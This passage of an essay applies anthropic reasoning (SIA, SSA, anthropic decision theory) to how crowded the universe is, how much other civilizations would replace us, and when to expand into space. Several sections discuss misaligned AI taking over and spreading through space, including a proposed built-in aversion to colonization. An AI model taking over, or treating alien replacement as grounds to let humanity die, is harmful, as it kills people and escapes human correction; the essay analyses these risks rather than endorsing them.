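Under SSA, the second and third hypotheses stay equally likely, because each implies that civilizations like ours exist somewhere. This depends on the universe being much larger than the part we can see. If the 10^22 stars in view were the only ones, the third hypothesis would imply only a 1 in 10^8 chance that anyone existed, and you would strongly favour the second even under SSA.

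ADT leaves the crowded and empty universes at 50% each. Suppose that every civilization in our position can set aside 60 galaxies for latecomers, and that in the crowded universe this prevents a conflict in which it would lose 100. Setting them aside gains each civilization 40 galaxies on balance if the universe is crowded and loses it 60 if the universe is empty. An average utilitarian expects a loss of 10 galaxies per civilization, so she keeps the galaxies. A total utilitarian also counts the civilizations that face the choice, 10^20 in the crowded universe and only 10^10 in the empty one. She expects a gain of ½ × 10^20 × 40 − ½ × 10^10 × 60, or about 2 × 10^21 galaxies, so she sets them aside, just as she would if SIA had convinced her that the universe was crowded.

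ADT and SIA can weight hypotheses differently, even for a total utilitarian. Suppose that under one hypothesis, life always arises on near-exact copies of Earth and nowhere else, while under a second, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because the first implies twice as many civilizations on planets like ours. Under ADT, the second can count for far more, because agents who evolved in very different places may still reason as we do and make the same choice.

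### How crowded the universe is under SIA

In reality, there is a continuous range of possibilities, but the calculation is similar. Let *f* again be the chance that a planet produces an expanding civilization that could have reached us, and *N* the number of planets from which one could have come. SIA multiplies the weight on each value of *f* by *f* itself, because doubling the chance of a civilization like ours doubles the expected number of them. Strictly, this applies only to the steps up to our present stage, since whether a civilization later expands doesn't affect whether it arises. The silence multiplies the weight by (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*Nf*).

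The product, *f* × e^(−*Nf*), rises until *f* reaches 1/*N* and then falls quickly. With *N* at 1.74 × 10^16, the peak is at about 5.7 × 10^-17. If every power of ten near the peak was about equally likely beforehand, the median estimate of *f* is 0.69/*N*, or 4.0 × 10^-17.

The estimate of *N* comes from a simulation that gave almost exactly these results, with a peak at 5.6 × 10^-17 and a median of 3.9 × 10^-17. Its prior was very pessimistic, with life typically starting on one planet in 10^100. A prior centred on life starting once per planet moved the median only to 4.0 × 10^-17.

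SIA therefore largely settles the disagreement about chemistry. The figures of 6% and more than 40% came from assuming that others will turn up if *f* is within a factor of 1,000 of the ceiling set by the silence. After the SIA update, about 99.9% of the probability is in that range, whether the curve for the origin of life is very wide or fairly narrow. This is because both curves are nearly level across that range, and SIA leaves almost no weight on lower values.

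The simulation then filled a region of about 400 billion galaxies with civilizations, covering the first 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Each civilization spread at 80% of light speed and kept whatever it reached first. When *f* was at its median, a civilization leaving Earth now got only 0.5% of the reachable universe. The average over all values of *f* was about 5%, because the few cases with a low *f* left us a lot of space.

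Without us, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of the space in our 5%, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty. The 64% is the *displacement share*, or *q*, and it matters for deciding how much good our survival does. The summary of the same work gives about 70%, but the detailed results give 64%.

The displacement share depends on when civilizations appear. It falls to 49% if planets formed earlier than the main model assumes and civilizations usually develop faster than ours did, and rises to 81% if planets formed later and civilizations usually develop more slowly. The speed of travel makes no difference, as long as craft can regain their speed along the way. If craft travelled twice as fast, the volume from which others could already have reached us would be eight times larger, and so would the volume that any civilization can go on to claim. We would then infer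 from the silence that civilizations are eight times rarer, which cancels the advantage of moving faster.

### Are we early?

Another argument that other civilizations exist starts from the hard-steps model and doesn't use SIA. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, the chance that a planet produces a civilization grows as the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would be a million times more likely to produce one. If planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, most civilizations should appear in the very distant future, which would make us extraordinarily early.

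Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. To explain why we appeared so early, they propose that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and that nobody can arise independently in space already taken. Every independent civilization would then have to appear before the universe fills, so our date would be fairly ordinary.

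Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with six as a middle estimate after some adjustments. They estimate how often expanding civilizations appear by assuming that our date is a typical one for such a civilization to start. They infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. If other civilizations spread at less than about a third of light speed, we would probably see vast regions that they had altered. If they spread at nearly light speed, they would already have reached most of the places from which anyone could see them, so nearly everyone left to look at the sky would see nothing.

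On these assumptions, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and if our descendants expand, they should meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations goes on to expand.

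A simpler explanation for our date is that planets of small stars are poor places for life. These planets tend to keep one side facing their star, and flares can strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues answer that these problems would rule out advanced life only if it had to evolve much as it did on Earth, and that planets covered by oceans would avoid most of them. Still, their puzzle arises only if advanced life requires several hard steps and long-lived planets can host it. If Mills and colleagues are right that our timing mostly reflects the slow build-up of oxygen, there may have been too few hard steps for our date to be early.

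### One model under every rule

Tristan Cook applied all these rules to a single model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time that any planet stays habitable, the speed of expansion, and the fraction of civilizations that expand, which Cook assumed is at least 1%. Cook used three priors, which differ in how many hard steps they favour. The middle one gives roughly even odds that a volume the size of the observable universe produces, on average, less than one civilization.

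This is how much weight each rule gives to our being alone in the observable universe, after updating on our date, our planet and the empty sky:

| Rule | Prior favouring few hard steps | Middle prior | Prior favouring many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, compared with civilizations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, compared with all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
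| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The figures for ADT aren't probabilities. They show how heavily to weigh the possibility of being alone when making a choice.

The two SSA rows depend on whether planets of long-lived stars can support civilizations. SSA favours hypotheses that make us typical of our reference class. If those planets are barren, we are typical anyway, and the date at which we appeared gives no reason to expect a deadline. If they are habitable, a deadline is one of the few things that could make us typical. The model's main prior leans towards these planets being barren, with a median limit on habitability of about 10 billion years.

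When Cook moved that median to 500 billion years, the probability of being alone under SSA fell from 85% to 58%. In another run, he ruled out any limit below 30 billion years and used broad priors for everything else. The probability of being alone was then 59%, or 40% if we count only the fact that nobody has reached us and allow that we might have overlooked visible expanding civilizations. The Center concludes that anyone certain such planets are habitable should think others most likely exist within our future reach. Only the 40% figure supports that conclusion, since 58% and 59% are closer to even odds.

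Hanson and colleagues also relied on a form of SSA but found a crowded universe. Cook argues that this is because they changed reference class halfway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they treated Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years. To show that we are early, they compared us with civilizations on all kinds of planets. If you use the narrow class throughout, there can be many hard steps, but we aren't very early, because new stars will become rare and nearly all civilizations on such planets will appear within the next 50 billion years. If you use the broad class throughout, our origin on a short-lived planet is evidence that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren.

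Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on Overcoming Bias that the result comes from Cook's priors, which put little weight on there being many hard steps or long-lived planets, although the median planet lasts about 5 trillion years. He argues that a deadline would also explain why we find ourselves on a short-lived planet, since it would come before most of the extra time on long-lived planets had passed.

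In the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, Cook answered that a deadline helps, but not enough. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has 15 billion years, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it is still 3^6, or 729, times more likely than Earth to produce a civilization. In one example from a simplified model, our situation was about 10,000 times less likely in a universe with long-lived planets and a deadline than in one with only short-lived planets and no deadline. Cook also accepted that his prior on the number of hard steps had been naive, because it ignored other evidence about how hard the steps were.

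Cook seems right that the reference class has to stay the same throughout. But his answer under SSA still depends heavily on a guess about small stars. Finding out whether their planets can keep an atmosphere for billions of years would do more to settle the matter than further argument about typicality.

Cook also searched a million randomly drawn worlds for the one that made our situation most likely, and found the same world under SIA and the narrower version of SSA. About 2.5% of civilizations in this world expand, at 80% of light speed. Some 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of space. An expanding civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the reachable universe, or some 20 million galaxies. SSA still favours an empty universe overall, because the prior contains so many more empty worlds.

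Even in this crowded world, we would probably wait about 1.5 billion years to see another civilization. The chance that light from another expanding civilization first reaches us within the next century is about one in twenty million, assuming we haven't already overlooked one. An AI that put off its first decisions until it could see another civilization would almost certainly wait far too long.

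### Why SIA predicts that few civilizations expand

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies the self-indication assumption (SIA) to how civilizations behave. Expanding civilizations leave less room for newcomers like us, especially if they expand fast. SIA gives more weight to universes with many newcomers like us, and therefore to universes in which few civilizations expand and those few expand slowly. The paper's model starts by treating every order of magnitude for the frequency of civilizations as equally likely. Applying SIA then divides the weight on each possible value of the expanding fraction by that value, and the weight on each possible expansion speed by the cube of that speed.

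The effect can be very large. Suppose two equally convincing experts disagree about the highest practical speed, one putting it at 10% of light speed and the other at 90%. The second speed is nine times the first, and nine cubed is 729, so under SIA you should be 99.9% sure of the slower one.

A perfect search of the sky that found nobody would cancel this shift, because civilizations are so common in the slow universes SIA favours that we ought to see some. If a partial search found nobody, it would cancel part of the shift. By Olson and Ord's formula, if a search that would have found half of the visible civilizations found none, your confidence in the slower speed would fall from 99.9% to about 63%. They don't estimate what fraction of visible civilizations our present data would have revealed.

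No search can cancel the other shift, towards thinking that few civilizations like ours go on to expand. If you first thought it equally likely that 50% or 1% of them do, SIA makes 1% fifty times as likely as 50%. Part of the reason so few expand could be harmless, such as a lack of interest in other galaxies. But SIA raises the probability of every independent obstacle that all such civilizations face, so it also makes extinction more likely. The shift would reverse only once a civilization had begun to expand, when its estimate of the fraction that do so would return to what it was before the SIA update.

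This pessimism matters less for action than it might seem, at least for a total utilitarian. If 1% of civilizations expand instead of 50%, there can be fifty times as many civilizations in our position, each with a fiftieth of the chance to shape the distant future, so their combined influence is about the same.

The amount of space each civilization gets does vary, so when Cook looked for the world that a total utilitarian using ADT should weigh most heavily, he found one quite unlike the world that best fitted our situation. In that world, about 90% of civilizations expand, only about 150 appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth gets 31% of the reachable universe, about half of what it could have taken with nobody else around. Other civilizations still exist, but such an agent should plan as though it had a great deal of space to lose.

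SIA no longer implies that expansion is rare if expanding civilizations run many simulations of people like us, because more expansion then means more observers in our position. Cook found this when he added simulations to the Center on Long-Term Risk's model. But under SIA, it would then be almost certain that we are in a simulation, possibly a short one.

Olson and Ord suggest using the prediction about speed to test SIA. If craft that travel at a large fraction of light speed turn out to be practical, that would count against SIA, and so against the pessimism about our survival that follows from it. Their example is Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aimed to send a small craft at 20% of light speed, which should meet unexpected difficulties if SIA is right. But the more thoroughly astronomers have already searched the sky, the weaker the prediction and the test become.

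### Problems for each rule

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one in which the universe contains a trillion observers and one in which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. By SIA, he says, the larger universe is already a trillion trillion times more likely, and he would keep betting on it even against strong experimental evidence.

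The same thing happens in the example with the stars. Suppose chemists found evidence that life hardly ever starts, and this evidence was a million times more likely on the third hypothesis than on the second. SIA's odds of 10^10 to 1 in favour of the second would fall only to 10,000 to 1. It is hard to accept that our existence alone should outweigh a discovery like that.

ADT makes the bet easier to accept. Armstrong explains that a total utilitarian can reasonably accept the philosopher's odds because, in the larger universe, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet, and she cares about all of their winnings. She doesn't have to believe that the experiment will come out her way. A philosopher who cares only about himself should bet at even odds.

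SSA avoids the philosopher's conclusion but needs a reference class, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. Cook's two classes gave similar answers, 85% and 89%, but the dispute with Hanson shows how much the choice can matter. SSA also leads to the *doomsday argument*. If humanity will have a very large future population, you are surprisingly early among humans, so you should expect a smaller one. If the reference class includes all observers, this is a reason to expect that civilizations in general won't fill the universe with people.

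ADT turns some of these problems into ethical ones. In the coupon example, the average utilitarian's limit of 50p assumed that nobody existed except the people the machine created. If he also cares about a large population elsewhere, he averages over nearly the same number of people in either case, and his limit rises almost to 67p. An average utilitarian who counts enough unconnected people therefore behaves like a total utilitarian. Many people's values fit neither theory. If an AI shared those values, ADT wouldn't give a clear answer until someone specified how much the AI cares about each additional world or person.

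Infinity is a problem for both rules that assign probabilities. SIA breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite, as it would be in a flat universe that goes on forever, and SSA breaks down if the actual number is infinite. Cook avoids this by considering a very large but finite region. ADT can handle some infinite cases, such as those with a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be.

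ADT still has a practical advantage for a total utilitarian, who can prepare for a crowded universe without first deciding whether SIA is true and without ignoring the chemists' evidence. Someone who rejects both SIA and total utilitarianism has much less reason to expect other civilizations, unless planets of small stars turn out to be well suited to life.

The table shows what the rules imply for an AI deciding whether to take each of two precautions against meeting other civilizations. One takes few resources and is worth taking if the probability of shared reach is above 10%. The other takes many and is worth taking if that probability is above 60%. The table uses Cook's middle prior and treats being alone in the observable universe as a rough stand-in for empty reach.

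| Rule | What the AI believes about company | Cheap precaution | Costly precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, with causal decision theory | Almost certain | Take it | Take it |
| SSA, compared with civilizations that haven't expanded | About 15% likely | Take it | Leave it |
| SSA, compared with all observers | About 11% likely | Too close to call | Leave it |
| ADT, total utilitarian | Keeps its ordinary probabilities, but acts as if almost certain | Take it | Take it |
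| ADT, average utilitarian | Keeps its ordinary probabilities, but acts as if company were about 11% likely | Too close to call | Leave it |

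## Weighing survival against good values when others may fill the space

An AI, or the people designing one, can improve the distant future by making it more likely that intelligence from Earth survives and spreads, and that whatever spreads has good values. If other civilizations would fill some of the gap left by our extinction, good values become more important relative to survival.

### What survival is worth

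Let *s* be the volume of space that intelligence from Earth would take if it survived and expanded, and *p* the probability that it does. Let *v* be the value it would create per unit of volume, and *a* the value per unit that other civilizations would create there instead. The displacement share, *q*, is the fraction of *s* that other civilizations would take if intelligence from Earth did not. In the simulation described earlier, *q* was 64%.

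If we expand, we create *sv*. Others lose the volume *qs*, and with it the value *qsa*. The net gain is *s*(*v* − *qa*). Since this happens with probability *p*, the expected value of our future, compared with a universe without us, is

*s* × *p* × (*v* − *q* × *a*).

Raising *p* by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × *s* × (*v* − *qa*). Someone who ignored other civilizations would think it was worth 0.01 × *s* × *v*. With *q* at 0.64, the true worth of preventing extinction compares with that estimate as follows:

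| What aliens would create in each unit of space | Worth of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 100% |
| Half as much value as we would | 68% |
| As much value as we would | 36% |
| As much harm as we would do good | 164% |

If aliens would create more than 1.56 times as much value as we would, our expansion does harm on balance. Someone who expects more suffering than happiness wherever civilizations spread should still want us to expand if aliens would be more than 1.56 times as bad as we would be.

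Raising *v* by a small amount *d* is worth *s* × *p* × *d*, which doesn't depend on *q* or *a*. Once we have taken a galaxy, others have lost it whether we use it well or badly, so the gain from using it better is the same however many other civilizations there are.

Suppose *p* is 80%, and with the same effort an AI could either raise *p* to 81% or raise *v* by 1%. With nobody else around, the extra survival is worth 0.01*sv* and the better values are worth 0.008*sv*, so improving survival is the better choice. If aliens are worth half as much as we are, the extra survival is worth 0.0068*sv*, which is less than the better values are worth. Improving values becomes the better choice once aliens are worth more than about 31% as much as we are.

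There may also be more room to improve *v*, since *p* can't rise above 100%. In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John guessed that a civilization from Earth would by default achieve about a millionth of the value it could. He admitted that the number wasn't well grounded, and the philosopher Will MacAskill thought it would be hard for anyone unsure about morality to stay that pessimistic. But even a much less pessimistic estimate would leave more to gain from improving values than from raising the chance of survival.

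That gain has to last, however. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while an improvement in values may fade over the following centuries. MacAskill replied that some arrangement of power or values is more likely to become permanent this century, for instance because an AI enforces it, than we are to go extinct. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also says that such lock-in may well happen within our lifetimes. If it doesn't, the case for working on values now is much weaker, whatever *q* is.

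### How much others would recover

In 2025 Maxime Riché published a series of posts on what follows if other civilizations would take most of the space we would otherwise settle. The introduction, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, adds a second hypothesis, that they would do about as much good with each unit of space as we would. If both are true, whether we expand matters little to the distant future, but what we do if we expand still matters a great deal. Riché would therefore give lower priority to preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, except for the sake of people in the nearer future. He would give higher priority to *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue good goals, and specifically to making alignment more likely in the cases where something from Earth does spread.

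*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a later post in the series, gives a best estimate of 84% for *q* and a cautious estimate of 64%, which comes from the simulation. To get the best estimate, Riché measured the area under the curve in a graph from Cook's model for a total utilitarian using anthropic decision theory. The result implied that about 16% of our space would stay empty without us. If 84% is right and aliens are worth as much as we are, preventing extinction is worth only 16% of what it would be in an empty universe.

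Riché thinks the estimate requires at least a weak form of evidential decision theory, in which you count your exact copies' actions among the effects of your choice. For a causal reasoner, he gives only upper limits on *q*, of 50% with Cook's starting assumptions and 1% with the simulation's. But both points apply only to a causal reasoner who rejects SIA. A causal reasoner who accepts SIA already expects a crowded universe, so she gets the same 84% without believing that anyone's choices are linked.

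Someone who rejects both ideas has little reason to accept the estimate. Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect. Riché answers that even someone unsure which decision theory is right should act on evidential decision theory, because it counts the effects of so many copies that it outweighs causal decision theory whenever the values the two assign are added together. He concedes that this isn't fully rigorous. The argument assumes that the two theories measure value on a common scale, and it would make a 1% credence in evidential theory decisive. A designer has good reason not to build an AI that reasons this way, since almost any theory could determine the AI's choices if the stakes it implied were large enough.

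Other civilizations would usually arrive later than we would, after some of the stars had burned out. Riché guesses that this loses about 6% of the resources, which lowers the estimate from 84% to 79%. The estimate would rise again if a different species might build a civilization on Earth after us and take much of the same space. By Riché's figures, Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. Mogensen doubts that evolution would produce a second species with technology that accumulates over generations, and he is probably right if human intelligence was one of the hard steps.

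MacAskill observed that these considerations could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed. A reduction that large could change a close decision, but an extinction-prevention project that was 20 times as cost-effective as the alternatives before the reduction would still be the better choice.

### What alien civilizations are worth

*a* is harder to estimate than *q* because we have only one civilization to study. Riché starts by assuming mediocrity, meaning that we should expect others to do about as much good as we would unless we know of something that sets us apart. He adds that there may be few ways to become an expanding civilization. The members of such a civilization probably have to cooperate in large groups, and the pressures that produced cooperation on Earth, such as kinship, repeated dealings and the need for a good reputation, may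 operate elsewhere too. In his series, he guesses that aliens would create 95–99% as much value per unit of space as we would, then uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying this by the 84% implies that if we went extinct, others would still create about three quarters of the value we would have created.

The pressures that civilizations share are better evidence of similar abilities than of similar aims. A species can cooperate closely with its equals and have no concern for anyone too weak to bargain. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) suspect that colonization by aliens would be worse than colonization by our descendants. They argue that what we would want after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of human brains, in a passage Riché quotes. Our descendants, they conclude, are therefore more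 likely than aliens to want the same things.

Their argument is weaker if there are moral facts that any careful thinker would discover, because aliens might then find them as easily as we would. But aliens would also have to care about these facts, and MacAskill is sceptical that even humans with advanced AI would all come to accept the right moral views and act on them.

Human history doesn't settle whether we are better than the average civilization. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are more prone to planned aggression than most primates.

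Aliens may not have feelings. One informal estimate puts the chance that many advanced species are sentient at only a quarter to a third. If a galaxy settled by aliens without feelings has little value, *a* is low and our survival is worth more. But someone mainly worried about suffering might prefer such aliens to us, since they couldn't suffer.

John objected to the whole comparison because he can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché replied that his claim is about how much value each kind of civilization can be expected to create, not how much anyone can change it. MacAskill then asked which version of us the average alien civilization should match, if our own efforts could make our future much better or much worse. Riché answered that this hardly matters as long as the versions differ by less than 1%. That answer undermines his own conclusion, because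 if our best efforts could change *v* by only 1%, there would be little point in prioritizing them. He allowed that the differences could be large for whoever chooses the values of the first superintelligent AI, which is the case that matters here.

MacAskill instead suggests comparing our prospects with those of a civilization drawn at random. One point of comparison is alignment, since aliens may fail at it too. One rough guess is that a third of technologically advanced species lose everything to an AI they build. Suppose that any civilization whose AI is aligned creates one unit of value per unit of space, and that a misaligned AI creates none. Then *a* is 0.67, and *v* is our own chance of aligning our AI.

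| Our chance of alignment, given that something from Earth expands | *v* − *qa*, with *q* = 0.64 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 40% | −0.03 |

With these assumptions, expansion from Earth does good on balance only if our chance of alignment is above 43%. If aligned aliens would create only half as much value as aligned humans, the threshold falls to 21%. In either case, raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the last column, whatever the starting chance.

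Even if aliens are friendly, much would still depend on what we do. By one estimate, the nearest are more than 100 million light-years away, which would leave us a sphere around Earth with a radius of perhaps 250 million light-years to fill. Using the earlier figures for the reachable universe, that sphere contains about 70,000 galaxies. Others might reach them eventually, but until then only we could use them. If aliens' values turn out to be very different from ours, most of what we value could depend on what happens in that sphere.

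### Influence on the civilizations we meet

The formula treats *a* as fixed, but we might change it. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that we can influence two things. One is how our descendants live until they meet alien civilizations, in roughly a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The other is how much they affect the mix of cultures afterwards, among perhaps hundreds of such civilizations. He concludes that we should try to become "worthy of emulating", and that our survival past the first meetings matters only if it improves the mix.

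This influence could be worth a lot. In the simulation, a civilization from Earth gets about 5% of the reachable universe on average. If nearly all the rest goes to others who are worth as much per galaxy as we are, then improving what they do by 1% is worth as much as improving what we do by 19%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the related point that if the universe already contains suffering our descendants could relieve, we have another reason to survive.

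Hanson's date for the first meetings depends on his disputed argument that we are early, but our influence on other civilizations matters whenever they share the region we can reach. That influence is hard to predict, because aliens with a billion years of their own history may have little interest in ours, and a civilization from Earth could make its neighbours worse as easily as better. The prospect of influence therefore makes it more valuable to survive with good values, and may make it less valuable to survive with bad ones.

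### Extinction and misaligned AI

MacAskill separates the end of humanity from the end of all intelligence that began on Earth, though people often count human extinction and takeover by a misaligned AI as the same disaster. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through space would cause the first without the second. In the formula, that outcome lowers *v* but not *p*, because something from Earth still expands.

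If others are coming, the two outcomes also have different effects on distant space. Extinction leaves the space for them, while an expanding AI takes it. Suppose that *q* is 0.64, aliens are worth half as much as an aligned civilization from Earth, and a misaligned AI creates nothing of value:

| What happens on Earth | Value in the space we could have taken, if others exist | If nobody else exists |
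|---|---|---|
| An aligned civilization expands | 100 | 100 |
| All intelligence dies out | 32 | 0 |
| A misaligned AI takes over but stays at home | 32 | 0 |
| A misaligned AI takes over and expands | 0 | 0 |

Based on this, Riché suggests a "Plan B" in which developers could give early AI systems an active aversion to colonizing space, and remove it once they were confident that they could correct the AI's goals. If alignment failed and the aversion held, the outcome would be worth 32 instead of 0. In an empty universe, the aversion would gain nothing in distant space, but it would also do little harm as long as developers could actually remove it.

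With the same numbers, some safety work can lower expected value. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance that everyone dies by ten percentage points, but raises the chance of an aligned future by only three points and the chance that a misaligned AI expands by seven. This gains 3 on the table's scale if we ignore other civilizations. When we count them, the safeguard also gives up 10% of 32, or 3.2, for a net loss of 0.2.

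These results depend heavily on the zero in the last row. John asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting aliens take over. Riché answered that it would be far worse, because alien civilizations have some chance of aligning their own AIs with good values, while an AI known to be misaligned has none. But if most alien civilizations also fail, our misaligned AI would mainly take space from other misaligned AIs, and the difference would shrink. A misaligned AI also might not leave the universe lifeless. MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80% chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover, and their lives could be good or terrible.

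An AI should never treat the hope that aliens will do better as a reason to let humanity die out. The formula covers only what happens in distant space and leaves out everyone on Earth who would die. Its result can also change sign with a modest change in *a*, which nobody can measure. An AI can reasonably use the formula to divide effort between projects that all protect people. For that choice, the possibility of other civilizations favours work on values, especially on making sure that no AI expands into space before people have good evidence of what it will do there.

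## Choosing when to expand and how fast

An AI that has good evidence of what it would do in space still has to decide when to leave and how fast to travel. These are separate decisions, even for an AI in a hurry, because waiting can make faster craft available. On a journey of a billion years, a small gain in speed makes up for a very long wait.

### How a launch might work

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization could reach other galaxies using technology that known physics allows. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first square kilometre of collectors provides power to mine material for more, so the work speeds up. If each batch takes five years to build and put in place, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the mining happens in the last four.

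The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, which fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. A probe coasts for nearly the whole journey, so a distant galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials. On arrival, the machine builds new collectors and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

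At 80% of light speed, the intergalactic launches would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use 11,400 years of that output.

The figure of 80% comes from the problem of stopping. The launchers stay behind, so a probe has to carry its own rocket and fuel for slowing down, and the fuel has to slow the rest of the fuel as well. This is the total mass that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for a probe that delivers 30 grams:

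| Speed to brake from | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 79 g |
| 80% | 32 million tonnes | 13.6 tonnes | 208 g |
| 99% | more than Jupiter | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

So 80% of the speed of light is roughly the highest speed at which a probe with a fusion rocket stays a manageable size. By the same equation, braking from 90% would take about 1,100 tonnes. The common assumption of 80% is therefore a guess about engines, and it could be too low or too high. A probe that could brake against a galaxy's magnetic field would need much less fuel, but nobody has built a fusion rocket, let alone one that works after coasting for a billion years.

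Dust is a problem for very fast probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for this by assuming 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, compared with two at 80%.

The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe that accelerates only once, to 80% of light speed, can reach only galaxies that are now within 7.6 billion light-years of Earth. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe could go about 60% further by stopping along the way to collect energy and accelerate again, which would roughly quadruple the volume within range. The calculations below assume that probes make these stops.

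### What a delay costs

We can compare delay with speed using a simple model in which galaxies are spread evenly, craft travel at a constant speed, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

If there are no other civilizations within our reach, all we lose by waiting is the galaxies that drift out of range. The reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so each year of delay loses 3/(16.5 × 10^9) of the reachable volume, or about 2 parts in 10 billion. The fraction is the same for slower craft, because their range and its yearly loss are smaller in the same proportion.

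In shared reach, delay also loses us space to neighbours. Suppose a neighbour expands at the same speed as us, *v*, and that without delay our frontiers would meet at a distance *R* from Earth. If we leave *τ* years late, the neighbour covers an extra distance *vτ* before we start. We then split the remaining gap equally, so the border is *vτ*/2 closer to us. With similar neighbours on every side, our territory is roughly a sphere, and it loses a fraction 3*vτ*/(2*R*) of its volume. If *R* is a billion light-years and *v* is 80% of light speed, that is about 1 part in a billion for each year of delay.

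Speed has a much larger effect. If there are no other civilizations within reach, expanding at 70% of light speed instead of 80% shrinks the radius we can reach by an eighth and leaves (0.7/0.8)^3, or 67%, of the volume. If we have neighbours who still expand at 80%, we cover 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or 46.7%, of the distance to each of them instead of 50%, which leaves 81% of the volume.

| | Empty reach | Borders a billion light-years away |
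|---|---|---|
| Lost by waiting a century | 1 part in 55 million | 1 part in 8 million |
| Lost by waiting a million years | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Lost by travelling at 70% of light speed instead of 80% | 33% | 19% |
| Longest wait worth accepting to get from 70% to 80% | about 2 billion years | about 170 million years |

If there are rivals, delay therefore loses us several times as large a share of what we would get, but centuries of preparation lose us little with or without rivals. Spending a century checking an AI's goals is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the whole future by more than one part in 8 million.

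Delay loses us fewer galaxies when there are rivals. If they confined us to a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years, which holds about 4.5 million galaxies, we would lose roughly one for every two centuries of delay. With no rivals, we would lose about two a year. Neighbours may also do some good with the galaxies we lose, so an AI that cares about the total good done, rather than its own share, has less reason to hurry in a crowded universe than in an empty one.

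Rivals also affect where to send probes. Sandberg points out that nearby space is likely to be free but limited, while others will probably have taken distant space before we arrive. Most of what we can gain lies at about the typical distance between civilizations. Since nobody knows that distance, Sandberg suggests dividing probes among all the distances we can reach, with shares that depend on how likely each spacing is.

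### What the model leaves out

The border might be much closer than a billion light-years. If it is 250 million light-years away, as in one estimate mentioned earlier, we lose about 0.5% of our volume by waiting a million years. Stars also burn fuel while we wait. A star like the Sun uses about a ten-thousandth of its fuel in a million years, about half the loss from expansion over the same time. Even with these corrections, waiting a century loses very little.

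The model also compares our speed with a fixed speed for everyone else, so we lose a fifth of our space because we are slower than our neighbours. Earlier, travel speed made no difference to how much space we should expect to get, but that result was about the speed available to all civilizations. If faster travel turns out to be possible, our neighbours can presumably use it too.

Staying on Earth may also be dangerous. If each century carries a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, that risk matters far more than the galaxies we would lose by waiting. But it is a reason to make Earth safer or settle a few nearby stars as insurance, not to rush to distant galaxies before deciding what to do with them.

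The most serious omission is competition between groups from Earth. If two groups leave at the same speed, the one that leaves a year earlier reaches every galaxy first. The later group could then lose everything it would have reached, instead of a billionth of it, by waiting a year.

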